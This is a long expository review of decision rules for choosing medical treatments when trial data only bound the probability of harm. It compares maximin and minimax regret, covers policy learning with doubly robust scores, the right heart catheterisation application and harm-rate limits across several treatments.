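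D'Adamo describes a version of regret, due to Kallus and Zhou, that measures losses only against an existing policy, such as a hospital's current practice. The doctor then changes that practice only if the whole interval favours the change. At w = 2 in the running example, two hospitals with the same trial and the same harm weight would each keep their current practice, even if one treats and the other does not. D'Adamo objects that somebody must choose the reference policy and defend the choice.

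Cui observes that when the interval contains zero, most applied researchers keep to standard care and wait for more conclusive studies. This makes sense if new studies can narrow the interval. But a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow the interval for harm, so the wait could last indefinitely.

### Arguments over maximin

Maximin on gain is the only one of the four rules guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline in every compatible model. It also has a well-known justification from axioms. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, credit Stoye with recommending this axiomatic method, in which one works out the patterns of choice each criterion implies and adopts the criterion whose patterns seem most sensible.

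Expected utility rests on the disputed axiom of independence, under which someone who prefers f to g should also prefer a coin toss between f and h to one between g and h, whatever h is. Maximin violates this axiom. At w = 2, a maximin doctor prefers not treating, worth 0, to treating, worth between -0.1 and 0.3. Let h be a bet that pays the opposite of the gain from treating, so it is worth between -0.3 and 0.1. A coin toss between treating and the bet is worth 0 on average in every model, while one between not treating and the bet is worth -0.15 in the worst model. The doctor therefore prefers the toss that includes treating, which reverses the original preference.

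The reversal is not obviously irrational, since the bet insures against treatment turning out badly. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms permit it. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that these axioms require independence only when h pays the same in every state of the world. This weaker condition, together with ambiguity aversion and more standard axioms, implies that a person maximises worst-case expected utility over some set of probability distributions. The axioms don't specify which distributions belong in the set, so they don't require a doctor to include every compatible model, however far-fetched.

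Critics usually complain that maximin is too pessimistic. Higbee notes that it rejects a new treatment unless the treatment beats the existing ones in every possible state. At w = 1.6 in the running example, treatment gains 0.3 in the best case and loses 0.02 in the worst, yet maximin rejects it. D'Adamo adds that maximin decisions are especially sensitive to small changes in the set of models, and quotes the statistician James Berger, who called using the principle for actual decisions "definitely suspect". When D'Adamo applied maximin to data from a job-training programme, the rule assigned nobody to training.

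Harm aversion strengthens this complaint. The harm weight w already reflects how much worse it is to harm a patient than to fail to help one, and maximin adds the assumption that harm is as common as the data allow. When the treatment does better on average, a doctor using maximin chooses it if w is at most t/U, while one minimising maximum regret without randomising chooses it if w is at most 2t/U. A maximin doctor with a weight of 2 therefore makes the same decisions as a regret-minimising doctor with a weight of 4. Anyone who wants that much caution could choose the higher weight openly.

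### Arguments over regret

D'Adamo reports that the economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret because it treats the possible states in a more balanced way and gives more reasonable decisions in practice. After the harm weight is applied, the rule counts a gain that the doctor misses by not treating the same as an equal loss that the doctor causes by treating. It also satisfies independence if one mixes every option on the menu with h in the same way.

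The main weakness of minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on what else is available. Suppose a second drug arrives with the same 80% recovery rate in its trial, and w = 2. The harm one drug does places no limit on the harm the other does, so the data allow either to be the harmful one. If the doctor prescribes the first drug, regret is greatest when that drug has a gain of -0.1 and the second has a gain of 0.3, which gives a regret of 0.4. Prescribing the second drug has the same worst-case regret. Prescribing neither has a worst-case regret of 0.3, so the rule now favors prescribing neither.

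A doctor who minimises worst-case regret without randomising prescribes a drug when it is the only one available, but prescribes neither when there are two equally promising drugs. This is odd, because the doctor would choose either drug if the only alternative were no treatment. If the doctor can randomise, adding the second drug instead raises the share of patients treated from 75% to 100%, half with each drug, and the worst-case regret is 0.2. A maximin doctor prescribes nothing whether one or both drugs are available.

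Under a regret rule, adding or removing an option can change the order of the others. Theorists have known this since Savage's 1951 paper, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), which adds that comparing options two at a time by regret can even produce a cycle. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a person is indifferent between three actions but prefers one of the remaining two once the third is withdrawn. Under worst-case expected utility, adding or removing options never changes the order of the others.

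The dependence on the menu has limits. Stoye found eight axioms that imply minimax regret, including a weakened form of the requirement that irrelevant options make no difference. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that adding a dominated option cannot change a choice based on regret. A drug company therefore couldn't sway the decision by adding a drug that is worse than an existing one in every model. The second drug in the example matters because it might be much better than the other, and a doctor who cares about missed opportunities has some reason to consider that. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this dependence on the menu to define what it means for a person to perceive ambiguity.

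Savage himself moved away from minimax rules. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) has a chapter of objections to them, including that the minimax rule "does not generate a simple ordering". In a new preface, written in 1971, he called such rules "ill-founded" and recommended personal probabilities.

A minimax rule is typically also the best response to some prior, called the least favourable prior. To compare the rule with personal probabilities, Lim and Park suggest asking whether it is reasonable to act as if one held that prior, updated on the data. When the regret rule uses a coin toss, the least favourable prior must make treating and not treating equally good on average, since otherwise there would be no reason to toss. So in the running example, the average of e under this prior is 0.3/w, which is 15% at w = 2 and 7.5% at w = 4. A doctor who minds harm twice as much thus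 acts as if harm were half as likely. That is hard to defend as a belief about the drug, although someone who uses regret because they have no such beliefs may not object.

More detailed information can also make the decision worse. Cui constructs a case in which a treatment raises the success rate by 20 percentage points in each of two groups, but the analyst relies on bounds for the effect because treated and untreated people may differ in hidden ways. If the analyst pools the groups, the midpoint of the interval is positive, and the regret criterion correctly leads to treating everyone. If the analyst separates them, the midpoint for one group is negative, and that group goes untreated. Cui warns that the other criteria can fail in the same way.

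### Tossing a coin

Treating 37.5% of patients at random is a form of diversification. In a large population, this does reduce worst-case regret, since the average shortfall per patient is at most about 0.19 whichever model is true. For a single patient, that figure is only an average over the possible results of random assignment. Once assigned, the patient is either treated, with a possible loss of 0.5, or untreated, with a possible missed gain of 0.3.

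Randomising also means treating patients with identical recorded characteristics differently, which doctors and policymakers may find unfair or impractical. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider only deterministic rules and leave randomised ones to later work. The experimental data produced by random assignment would be of little benefit here, because they would only measure the same two success rates again.

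### When the interval itself is uncertain

The rules above take a and b as exact. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study the case where the decision-maker has only noisy estimates and must choose a rule before seeing them. In their setting, even unlimited data would only bound the treatment effect, whereas data from a trial of a possibly harmful drug reveal the treatment effect and leave only the harm uncertain. In their main example, a policymaker has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and assumes that the effect differs little between countries with similar characteristics.

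Their first result is that every rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in all states and better in some. Even a rule that adopts the policy only when the estimates look bad is admissible. When data do identify the effect, admissibility can rule out many rules. In a simple case with one noisy estimate, it leaves only rules that adopt the policy when the estimate is above some cutoff.

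They also show that maximin can make it optimal to ignore all data and keep the status quo. If we measure gain over the status quo, keeping it gains 0 in every state. Any other rule gains at most 0 in a state where the new policy is useless or worse, so its worst case can't be better. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who must commit to a rule before a drug trial, because the drug might turn out to be useless. The result comes from taking the worst case over every state that was possible before the data arrived. The bounds don't cause it, since Manski had already found a similar result for an innovation whose effect the data do identify. Maximin on the interval from a to b avoids this by considering only models that fit the trial results.

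Minimax regret has a different problem in their setting. If the bounds are wide compared with the sampling error, infinitely many rules achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret. Their example compares two such rules using figures based on an earlier empirical study. One adopts the policy for everyone when the estimate from the most similar country is high enough, for no one when it is low enough, and for a proportion that rises linearly in between. The other follows a smooth curve and always leaves some people out. When the estimate equals the largest difference the policymaker thinks possible between the two countries, the straight-line rule covers everyone and the smooth one about 90%. Any mixture of the two rules is also optimal.

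Among these rules, Montiel Olea and colleagues propose the straight-line rule, which randomises over the narrowest range of estimates. In this example, when sampling error is small, it is almost the same as estimating a and b and treating a share b/(b - a). If the decision-maker knows the interval exactly, b/(b - a) is the only minimax-regret solution, a result they credit to Manski. Their proof that there are many optimal rules assumes that any possible effect could also have had the opposite sign. Harm probabilities cannot be negative, so the proof does not directly cover a harm interval estimated from a finite trial.

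## Learning a treatment rule from trial data

Besides the two overall success rates, a trial records each patient's age, test results and medical history, and a treatment may work much better for some kinds of patient than for others. A policy is a rule that uses such characteristics to decide whom to treat. When the data give only an interval for harm, an analyst can learn a policy by applying maximin or minimax regret to every kind of patient at once, using success rates estimated from a finite sample.

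### Thresholds on the success rates

For a costless treatment, both criteria turn into simple conditions on m0 and m1 once we fill in the upper bound on harm, U = min(m0, 1 - m1). Maximin on gain recommends treatment when t is at least w × U. If m0 + m1 is below 1, then m0 is smaller than 1 - m1, so U = m0. The condition becomes m1 - m0 ≥ w × m0, or

m1 ≥ (1 + w) × m0

If m0 + m1 is above 1, then U = 1 - m1 and the condition is m1 - m0 ≥ w × (1 - m1). Adding 1 - m1 to both sides gives

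1 - m0 ≥ (1 + w) × (1 - m1)

So the treatment must multiply the success rate by at least 1 + w when success is the rarer outcome, or divide the failure rate by at least 1 + w when failure is rarer.

Minimax regret without randomisation makes the same decisions as maximin with half the harm weight, so its thresholds have w/2 in place of w. For example, when m0 + m1 is below 1, the doctor treats if m1 is at least (1 + w/2) × m0. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive all of these thresholds, using u_l/u_g for our 1 + w.

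In the running example, treatment cuts the failure rate from 50% to 20%, a factor of 2.5. Maximin therefore recommends treating up to w = 1.5, and regret up to w = 3, as before. For w = 2, the next table gives the lowest success rate under treatment at which each criterion recommends treating.

| Success rate untreated | Maximin treats from | Regret treats from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30% | 20% |
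| 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 83% | 75% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% |

Maximin requires an improvement of 20 percentage points in the first row, 50 in the second and about 7 in the last. A doctor with one fixed harm weight can therefore accept a modest improvement for one group of patients and reject a much larger one for another, because the data are consistent with more harm in the second group.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also consider negative weights, which suit a decision-maker who minds failing to save a patient more than harming one. Treatment then looks better when it harms more patients, because every extra patient harmed implies an extra patient saved. The worst case for treatment is now the lowest possible harm, and maximin on gain recommends treatment exactly when it raises the success rate, whatever the weight. The weight now affects the comparison with always treating instead. At w =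 -0.5, with m0 + m1 below 1, that comparison recommends treatment even if it halves the success rate, while the regret rule recommends treatment as long as the success rate under treatment is at least two-thirds of the untreated rate.

### The learning procedure

Ben-Michael and colleagues have the analyst pick a policy class, such as cutoffs on one test result or small decision trees, and search it for the policy with the best worst case. The analyst could instead estimate m0 and m1 for each kind of patient and apply the thresholds directly, but the resulting policy might be too complicated for a doctor to check, and errors in the estimates would directly affect the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that treatment was as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics and that every patient had some chance of either action, both of which are true in a randomised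 trial.

The analyst first fits two models. One predicts a patient's chance of success with and without treatment, and the other predicts the chance that the patient received treatment. Each patient's predictions come from models fitted to other patients, a method called cross-fitting, so the patient's own outcome cannot influence them.

Next, the analyst combines the predictions with the observed outcomes into doubly robust scores. An untreated patient's score for treatment is just the predicted success rate under treatment. For a treated patient, the analyst adds a correction:

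score = prediction + (outcome - prediction) / probability of treatment

Suppose that half the patients of a certain kind were treated, and that 80% of such patients recover if treated but the model predicts only 60%. An untreated patient scores 0.6. A treated patient who recovers scores 0.6 + 0.4/0.5 = 1.4, and one who dies scores 0.6 - 0.6/0.5 = -0.6. The treated patients average 0.8 × 1.4 - 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.0, so the correction brings the average over everyone to 0.8, the true rate.

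The scores also average to the true rate if the predictions are right but the treatment probabilities are wrong, since the corrections then average to zero. They are called "doubly robust" because only one of the two needs to be right. In a randomised trial the analyst knows the treatment probabilities, so the scores are right on average even if the predictions are poor. Each patient also gets a score for the baseline, calculated in the same way.

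The third step is to work out which formula for U applies to each patient. The worst-case gain from treatment, a, is

m1 - (1 + w) × m0 if m0 + m1 is below 1

(1 + w) × m1 - m0 - w otherwise

Each formula is a weighted sum of the success rates, so the analyst can replace the rates with the scores once they know which formula to use. With the true success rates, the right formula is the one that gives the larger number, because U is the smaller of m0 and 1 - m1. With scores, the analyst treats the choice as a yes/no classification. The simplest method is to check whether the two predicted success rates add up to more than 1, and the alternative is to train a separate classifier on the scores. Choosing the formula that gives the larger number for each patient's scores would not work, because individual scores can range as widely as -0.6 to 1.4, and the larger of two noisy numbers is too high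 on average.

Minimax regret requires more classifications because the regret from a decision depends on whether the compatible models agree about treatment. For a costless treatment, the analyst must also classify whether treatment raises the success rate and whether maximin would already recommend it. A treatment with a cost requires four classifications in all.

Each patient now has a single number, which estimates how much a policy's worst-case performance improves if it treats patients like this one. Under maximin, the number estimates a. Under regret, it estimates b if treatment is better under every compatible model, a if treatment is worse under every one, and a + b if it is better under some and worse under others. The last step is to find the policy in the chosen class with the largest total of these numbers over the patients it would treat. This is a weighted classification problem,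 which standard software can solve. The sign of a patient's number gives the correct label, "treat" or "don't treat", and its size gives the penalty for a wrong label.

The policy may use fewer characteristics than the models do. If the data are observational, the models must include every characteristic that affected both treatment and outcome, but a doctor might want a policy based on two test results. Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for this by computing the bounds from success rates that depend only on the characteristics the policy uses. This makes the bounds on harm wider, because fewer characteristics divide patients into coarser groups.

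### How far the learned policy can fall short

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove two bounds on how much worse the learned policy's worst case can be than that of the best policy in the class. Theorem 4.1 covers maximin on gain and its counterpart for negative weights, and Theorem 4.2 covers minimax regret. Both bounds hold with high probability and include three sources of error.

The first is overfitting, since a policy may look good only because it fits accidents of the sample. This part of the bound is larger for more flexible policy classes. For a class of fixed flexibility, it halves when the number of patients quadruples. It also grows when some patients were very likely to receive one of the two actions. If η is the smallest chance that any patient had of receiving either action, the bound contains the factor (6 + η)/η, which is 13 in a trial that splits patients equally and 61 if η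 is 10%.

A second error comes from the two prediction models. Because the scores are doubly robust, the models' errors enter the bound only as a product, which is about 0.01 if each error is about 0.1. Learning a policy from average outcomes alone, with no harm penalty, involves the same two sources of error.

The third source is specific to harm. The analyst may use m0 for U where 1 - m1 is smaller, or the reverse. This makes U too large by the difference between the two, |m0 + m1 - 1|, so a mistake about a patient near the boundary matters little. At m0 = 0.5 and m1 = 0.52, it raises the upper bound on harm only from 0.48 to 0.5. The resulting loss is proportional to the size of the harm weight w and is zero at w = 0.

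How quickly this third error shrinks depends on how many patients are close to the boundary. When patients are spread fairly evenly around it and the analyst classifies them by adding the two predictions, the error shrinks with the square of the largest prediction error. An analyst who trains a separate classifier needs a flexible one, because a classifier too simple to capture the true boundary leaves an error that more data cannot remove. The policy class can be simple without weakening the guarantee, because the guarantee is relative to the best policy in that class.

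The bound for minimax regret has extra terms for mistakes about whether treatment raises the success rate, and for the errors of the two policies that mark where the compatible models agree. These terms weaken the guarantee, but they do not show that regret policies are harder to learn in practice.

### When more patients stop helping

Both theorems concern the worst case, which the data identify, but the loss patients actually suffer depends on the true harm probability. To study this loss, Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a simulation in which they set the share of each response type and so knew the oracle rule.

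Each simulated patient had one characteristic, which determined the chances of being saved by treatment, harmed by it, or well or ill regardless. A coin flip assigned treatment. The researchers drew 1,000 samples at each of five sizes, from 100 to 10,000 patients, and from each sample learned a minimax-regret policy with a cutoff on the characteristic. They tried ratios above and below 1 for the loss from a harmful treatment relative to the gain from a useful one.

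At a ratio of 1, where the harm weight is zero, the true regret kept falling as the samples grew. At other ratios it fell at first and then levelled off at a value that depended on the ratio. When the ratio was well below 1, it hardly fell. The classifications became steadily more accurate, so poor estimation does not explain why the regret stopped falling. The cutoff may contribute a little, because the oracle rule did not have to use one, but the policies at a ratio of 1 also had to use a cutoff and kept improving. The remaining regret was small in this simulation, at most about 0.025 on a scale where saving a patient counts as 1, but it could be larger with response types other than those the researchers chose.

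Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, propose a way to check whether a larger sample would still be useful when observational data have hidden confounders, meaning unrecorded causes of both treatment and outcome. They compute the range of effects allowed by each distribution that is statistically consistent with the sample, then keep the values that all the ranges share. If the shared values include both gains and losses, then with high probability more data of the same kind will not settle the decision.

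The same reasoning works for harm. Take the running example at w = 2, and suppose we know that m0 is exactly 0.5. With 100 treated patients, the 95% confidence interval for m1 runs from 72% to 88%. At 72% the gain lies between -0.34 and 0.22, and at 88% it lies between 0.14 and 0.38. The values shared by both ranges, 0.14 to 0.22, are all gains, so a larger trial might still show that treatment is the better choice. With 10,000 treated patients, the shared values run from about -0.08 to 0.29, which includes both losses and gains. The doctor then has good evidence that further trials of this kind would not help with this decision.

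### The catheterisation study

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which a doctor inserts a catheter into the pulmonary artery. Its results can lead to life-saving treatment, but the procedure is invasive. A controversial study from 1996 found that it increased mortality on average.

The data from that study cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 were catheterised. A good outcome is survival for 30 days. Doctors chose whom to catheterise, so the analysis assumes that the 66 recorded characteristics account for every relevant difference between the two groups. On that assumption, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that catheterisation raised 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

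They set the gain from saving a patient at 1 and varied the loss from killing one from 0.5 to 2, so the harm weight ran from -0.5 to 1. For each value they learned one policy by minimax regret and another by comparison with a constant policy. The constant policy was to never catheterise when the ratio of loss to gain was above 1, which is maximin on gain, and to always catheterise when it was 1 or below. If these two constant policies had been swapped, the ratio would have had no effect.

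Their first policies use only two facts about a patient: the predicted probability that the patient will live another two months, and whether the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order. A patient gets the catheter if the survival probability is below a cutoff, with separate cutoffs for patients with and without an order. At a ratio of 1, the cutoff is 50% for patients without an order, and no patient with an order gets the catheter. The procedure also seems to help patients without an order whose survival probability is above 80%, but a policy with one cutoff cannot include them without including everyone between 50% and 80%.

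As the ratio falls, the comparison with always catheterising gives higher cutoffs, until almost all patients without an order and most of those with one get the catheter, even though it lowers their survival on average. As the ratio rises, maximin lowers the cutoff until nobody gets the catheter. The regret rule moves the cutoffs in the same directions, but not as far. At a ratio of 0.5, patients with an order still don't get the catheter, and at a ratio of 2, some patients with a low chance of survival still do.

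The thresholds explain why modest weights have large effects. Overall 30-day mortality is around 30%, so in most groups of patients death is less common than survival. For these groups, at a ratio of 2, where w = 1, maximin requires the catheter to cut mortality by at least half, and regret requires it to cut mortality by at least a third. Few groups are likely to meet either condition when the procedure raises mortality on average.

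Ben-Michael and colleagues then learned decision trees up to three splits deep, using the ten clinical variables that best predicted differences in the catheter's effect. Under both criteria, the trees again assign the catheter to more patients as the ratio falls below 1 and to fewer as it rises above 1. The share of patients assigned the catheter changes less under regret.

For the trees learned by comparison with a constant policy, they also computed two worst cases: the largest share of all patients that the policy could harm by catheterising them, and the largest share of all patients that it could fail to save by not catheterising them.

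| Policy | Could be harmed | Could miss a benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catheterise almost nobody | Almost none | Up to 25% |
| Ratio of 1 | Up to 6% | Just over 18% |
| Catheterise almost everybody | Up to 30% | Almost none |

The figures of 30% and 25% both come from the compatible model with the most harm. In any model, the saved share equals the harmed share plus the treatment effect, which is estimated here at -4.5 points. So if catheterising everybody would harm 30% of patients, it would save about 25%, and catheterising nobody would deny those 25% the benefit. The negative effect also means that catheterising everybody would harm at least 4.5% of patients, if the estimate is right.

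Moving from the middle policy to almost no catheterisation removes a possible harm to 6% of patients but raises the share who could miss a benefit from about 18% to 25%. It also raises expected mortality, which is lowest at a ratio of 1. The *Supplement to “Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities”* plots estimated mortality for a simpler set of policies, which ranges from roughly 29% to 33%. Mortality is highest under policies that catheterise many patients and intermediate under policies that catheterise very few. A harm-averse hospital would therefore accept some extra deaths on average in return for fewer deaths that the procedure itself might cause.

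The study shows how much the decisions depend on the weight and the criterion, but not which policy would have served these patients best. Nobody knows which of them the catheter harmed, and if doctors chose which patients got it for reasons missing from the records, even the estimated average effect could be wrong.

### Outcomes with more than two levels

For a continuous outcome such as months of survival, Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest taking the average effect and subtracting a fixed penalty for every patient whom treatment leaves worse off. The penalty is the same whether a patient loses a day or ten years, whereas under harm-penalised utility it would grow with the loss. The bounds on the share of patients harmed depend on the full distribution of outcomes under each action, so an analyst must estimate those distributions instead of two success rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues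 do not extend their error bounds to this case.

When outcomes are ordered, such as health rated from "poor" to "excellent", calculating an average effect requires a number for each level. The data don't determine whether the step from poor to fair is as large as the step from good to excellent. Assigning a utility to every pair of potential outcomes would avoid this problem, but with five levels, that means specifying 25 utilities.

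Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, divide patients into those whose outcome is strictly better with treatment and everyone else. Treating a patient in the first group brings a gain, and treating one in the second brings a loss. If we scale these so that the gain is 1 - C and the loss is C, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of strict benefit exceeds C, which is one half when the gain and loss are equal.

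As with harm, data only bound the probability of strict benefit. For any level j, the share of patients who benefit is at least the share who reach j with treatment minus the share who reach it without. The largest of these differences across all levels is the lower bound. Anyone who benefits must either end up above j with treatment or below j without it, so the share who benefit is at most the sum of those two shares. The smallest of these sums across all levels is the upper bound.

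Suppose that without treatment 40% of patients end up in poor health, 30% in fair health and 30% in good health, and that with treatment the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. Treatment raises both the share in at least fair health and the share in good health by 20 points, so at least 20% of patients benefit. At most 70% can benefit, because the other 30% would be in good health without it. Under the minimax-regret rule, the doctor treats if C is below the midpoint of these bounds, 45%.

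This rule puts patients whom treatment harms in the same group as patients whom it leaves unchanged and counts both as the same loss, so it is not harm-averse. With a yes/no outcome, the probability of strict benefit is the saved share, t + e. In the running example, that share is 30% in the no-harm model and 50% in the 20% model, so treatment scores highest under the rule in the model where it harms the most people. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' table of gains and losses, C is a loss from treating anyone, with no extra loss for harm. Zhang and colleagues' method therefore suits a decision-maker who wants to avoid pointless treatment, but one who wants to avoid harm would need to put harmed patients in a third group.

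Learning such a policy involves the same steps as before, but with more formulas to choose from, since each level supplies a possible lower and upper bound. Zhang and colleagues replace the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound with weighted averages that lean heavily towards them. This smooths out the points where one formula takes over from another, and lets them add a correction like the one in the doubly robust scores. Their error bound shows that averages that lean more heavily are closer to the true bounds but magnify errors in the predicted outcomes.

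They tested the two additions separately, on simulated data with three, five and eight outcome levels and with prediction errors of controlled size. The correction often helped, while smoothing made little difference. With three levels, 5,000 patients and moderate prediction errors, the learned policy's worst-case regret exceeded the best achievable by 0.092 without either addition, by 0.0066 with the correction alone and by 0.0062 with both.

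With eight levels, the uncorrected method usually found the better policy. In one setting with 1,000 patients, its excess regret was 0.003, compared with 0.013 for the corrected method. Yet the corrected method estimated the regret itself far more accurately, with a typical error of 0.04 against 0.17. The uncorrected method likely found better policies because, with eight levels, the midpoint of the bounds was usually well above the chosen C of 0.35. Treating nearly everybody was then close to optimal, and the extra noise from the correction could only move the analyst away from that policy.

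Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to 8,319 people in a US Census Bureau survey, all with jobs and retirement accounts. The treatment was having an account through one's main employer, and the outcome was self-rated health on a five-level scale. With both additions, the learned policies assigned such an account to about 80% of people at C = 0.25, 50% at C = 0.30 and 20% at C = 0.35. The loss from a useless account is one-third of the gain from a useful one at C = 0.25, and 43% of it at C = 0.30. Few people could make this value judgement so precisely, yet the small change reverses the recommendation for almost a third of the sample. Without the additions, the share assigned an account fell even more abruptly, from 97% to 26%.

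## Capping the worst-case harm rate

Few doctors could say whether killing a patient is two or three times as bad as failing to save one, yet the answer can decide who gets treated. They may find it easier to name a harm rate they would accept, such as 5% of patients. A decision-maker can then maximise the average outcome subject to that limit, instead of penalising harm. Because trial data only bound the harm rate, a cautious decision-maker requires the policy to stay within the limit in every model consistent with the data.

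*Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method for learning such policies from data. It restricts the coupling by assuming that, among patients with the same characteristics, those who would do well untreated are at least as likely as the others to do well treated. Later papers dropped this assumption, extended the approach to several treatments, and showed how to stay within the limit with a finite sample.

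### Spending a harm budget

Suppose that a doctor sorts patients into groups by their recorded characteristics, and that a trial gives the treatment effect t and the upper bound on harm U for each group. If a group makes up a share q of the population and the doctor treats a share p of it, the average outcome rises by q × p × t, and the harm rate rises by at most q × p × U. The coupling in one group places no restriction on the coupling in another, so a single compatible model can have the maximum harm in every group. The problem is therefore to choose p for each group so as to

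maximise the sum of q × p × t

keeping the sum of q × p × U at or below the limit B

This is a knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable contents. When the goods are divisible, like flour, it is best to pack them in order of value per unit of weight. Here the value is t and the weight is U, so the doctor treats groups in order of the priority score t/U until the limit is reached, which may leave only part of the last group treated. A group with a positive effect and no possible harm comes first, and a group with no positive effect gets no treatment.

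This order is best because shifting the harm budget between groups cannot improve a policy that follows it. Suppose a policy instead treats patients in a group with a score of 3 and leaves patients in a group with a score of 6 untreated. Shifting 0.001 of the harm budget from the first group to the second loses 0.003 in average outcome and gains 0.006.

If w is the score of the last group treated, the doctor treats every group for which t/U is above w, which is the same as

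t - w × U > 0

This is the earlier maximin rule, except that the limit now determines the harm weight w. A stricter limit gives a higher w, and a limit loose enough to treat every group with a positive effect gives w = 0. Tightening the limit by one percentage point lowers the average outcome by about w points. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) proves the corresponding result for a known harm probability e, then replaces e with U to cover the worst case.

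Ben-Michael and colleagues make the same connection between a limit and maximin on gain, and point out that the minimax-regret objective cannot be rewritten this way. But for a costless treatment, the regret rule without randomisation is equivalent to maximin with half the harm weight, so it selects groups in the same order and goes further down the list. Once a decision-maker has fixed the limit, the choice between the two criteria makes no difference.

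The running example has one group, with t = 0.3 and U = 0.2. A 5% limit on the worst-case harm rate lets the doctor treat a quarter of the patients, chosen at random, which raises the recovery rate from 50% to 57.5%. The limit therefore brings back random treatment of patients who look identical, and the objections already discussed apply again, whereas a maximin doctor with a fixed harm weight would treat everybody or nobody.

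A limit that sounds moderate can be very strict. Wu and colleagues mention Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis that the US regulator approved in 2001 after a trial with 1,690 patients. About 31% of the control group died within 28 days, and the drug lowered this by about 6 percentage points. On these figures U is 25%, so a limit of 5% would have let doctors treat only a fifth of patients, and mortality would have fallen by 1.2 points instead of 6. The limit also would not have counted serious bleeding, a known side effect that rose by 1.5 percentage points with the drug, unless it was fatal within the 28 days. The manufacturer withdrew Xigris in 2011.

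### A limit compared with a weight

In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) defend a limit on harm for policymakers, who can rarely expect a policy to harm nobody. They discuss an example by Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. They leave open the hard question of whether to withhold the treatment from men, but argue that women should come first if not everyone can have it. The priority score also ranks women first whenever the data show that they face less possible harm for the same benefit.

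A limit and a weight are equivalent only within one population. Suppose a new group of patients with a high score arrives at a hospital that has already reached its harm limit. Treating them counts toward the limit, so the hospital must stop treating some patients in another group, although nothing about that group has changed. With a fixed weight, the decision for each group depends only on that group's t and U.

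The harm rate is also an average over everyone, treated and untreated, so the limit's effect depends on who is counted. A limit of 5% allows at most 5 harmed patients in 100. If a hospital adds 100 patients whom nobody would consider treating, the same limit allows 10 harmed patients among the original 100. The population must therefore be defined in a way that the decision-maker cannot change afterwards.

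Scauda and colleagues note that the limit controls expected harm across the whole population, so all of the harm could fall on one subgroup. A separate limit for each subgroup would prevent this, but a single ranking by t/U would no longer solve the optimization problem.

### Choosing among several treatments

Scauda and colleagues study populations in which people already receive one of several treatments and a new policy may switch them to another. A switch harms a person who does worse on the new treatment than they would have on the current one. The policymaker sorts people into cells by their characteristics and current treatment, and decides which cells to switch and to which treatment.

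For yes/no outcomes, Scauda and colleagues prove that an optimal policy takes the cells in order of t/U, where t and U describe a switch to the best treatment for that group, and moves people directly to that treatment. It skips any treatment that is better than a person's current one but not the best. The authors call this "leapfrogging".

Their numerical example has two groups and three treatments, here called A, B and C, which make six cells of equal size. The best treatment for group 1 is B, with a success rate of 65%, and the best for group 2 is C, with a success rate of 95%. Two of the cells already receive their best treatment, and the table shows the other four.

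| Cell | Current success rate | Rate on best treatment | t | U | t/U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 on A | 15% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| Group 1 on C | 20% | 65% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 |
| Group 2 on A | 55% | 95% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Group 2 on B | 65% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |

Switching all four cells would raise the average success rate by 0.275 and could harm 7.5% of the population. Suppose the limit is 0.02. Ranking by t/U, the policymaker first switches the people in group 2 who are on A to C. They are a sixth of the population, so the switch gains 0.40/6 = 0.067 and uses 0.05/6 = 0.0083 of the limit. Switching those in group 2 who are on B to C gains another 0.05 and uses another 0.0083. The remaining 0.0033 is enough to switch 13% of the people in group 1 who are on A, for a gain of 0.011. The total gain is about 0.128.

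A policymaker who ranked the cells by treatment effect would start with group 1 on A, where t is largest. Switching 80% of that cell uses up the whole limit and gains 0.067, about half as much. This comparison depends on being able to switch part of a cell. If the policymaker had to switch whole cells and skipped any that would break the limit, either ranking would lead them to switch the two cells in group 2 and gain 0.117.

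Group 2 also illustrates why leapfrogging works. Moving its patients from A to B would raise their success rate by 10 points and could harm up to 35% of them, while moving them to C would raise it by 40 points and could harm at most 5%. The largest share of patients a switch could harm is the smaller of the current treatment's success rate and the new treatment's failure rate. The best treatment has the lowest failure rate, so switching to it offers the largest gain with no more possible harm than switching to any alternative. The full proof is longer because a policy can make several kinds of switch at once, and a single compatible model may not produce the maximum harm from all of them.

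When outcomes have more than two levels, the result requires three further conditions. The best treatment must give at least as high a chance as any other of reaching each level of outcome, a property called stochastic dominance. One large loss must count for no more harm than the smaller losses that add up to it. Finally, the limit must apply across all compatible models, because an assumption that excludes some of them can invalidate the proof.

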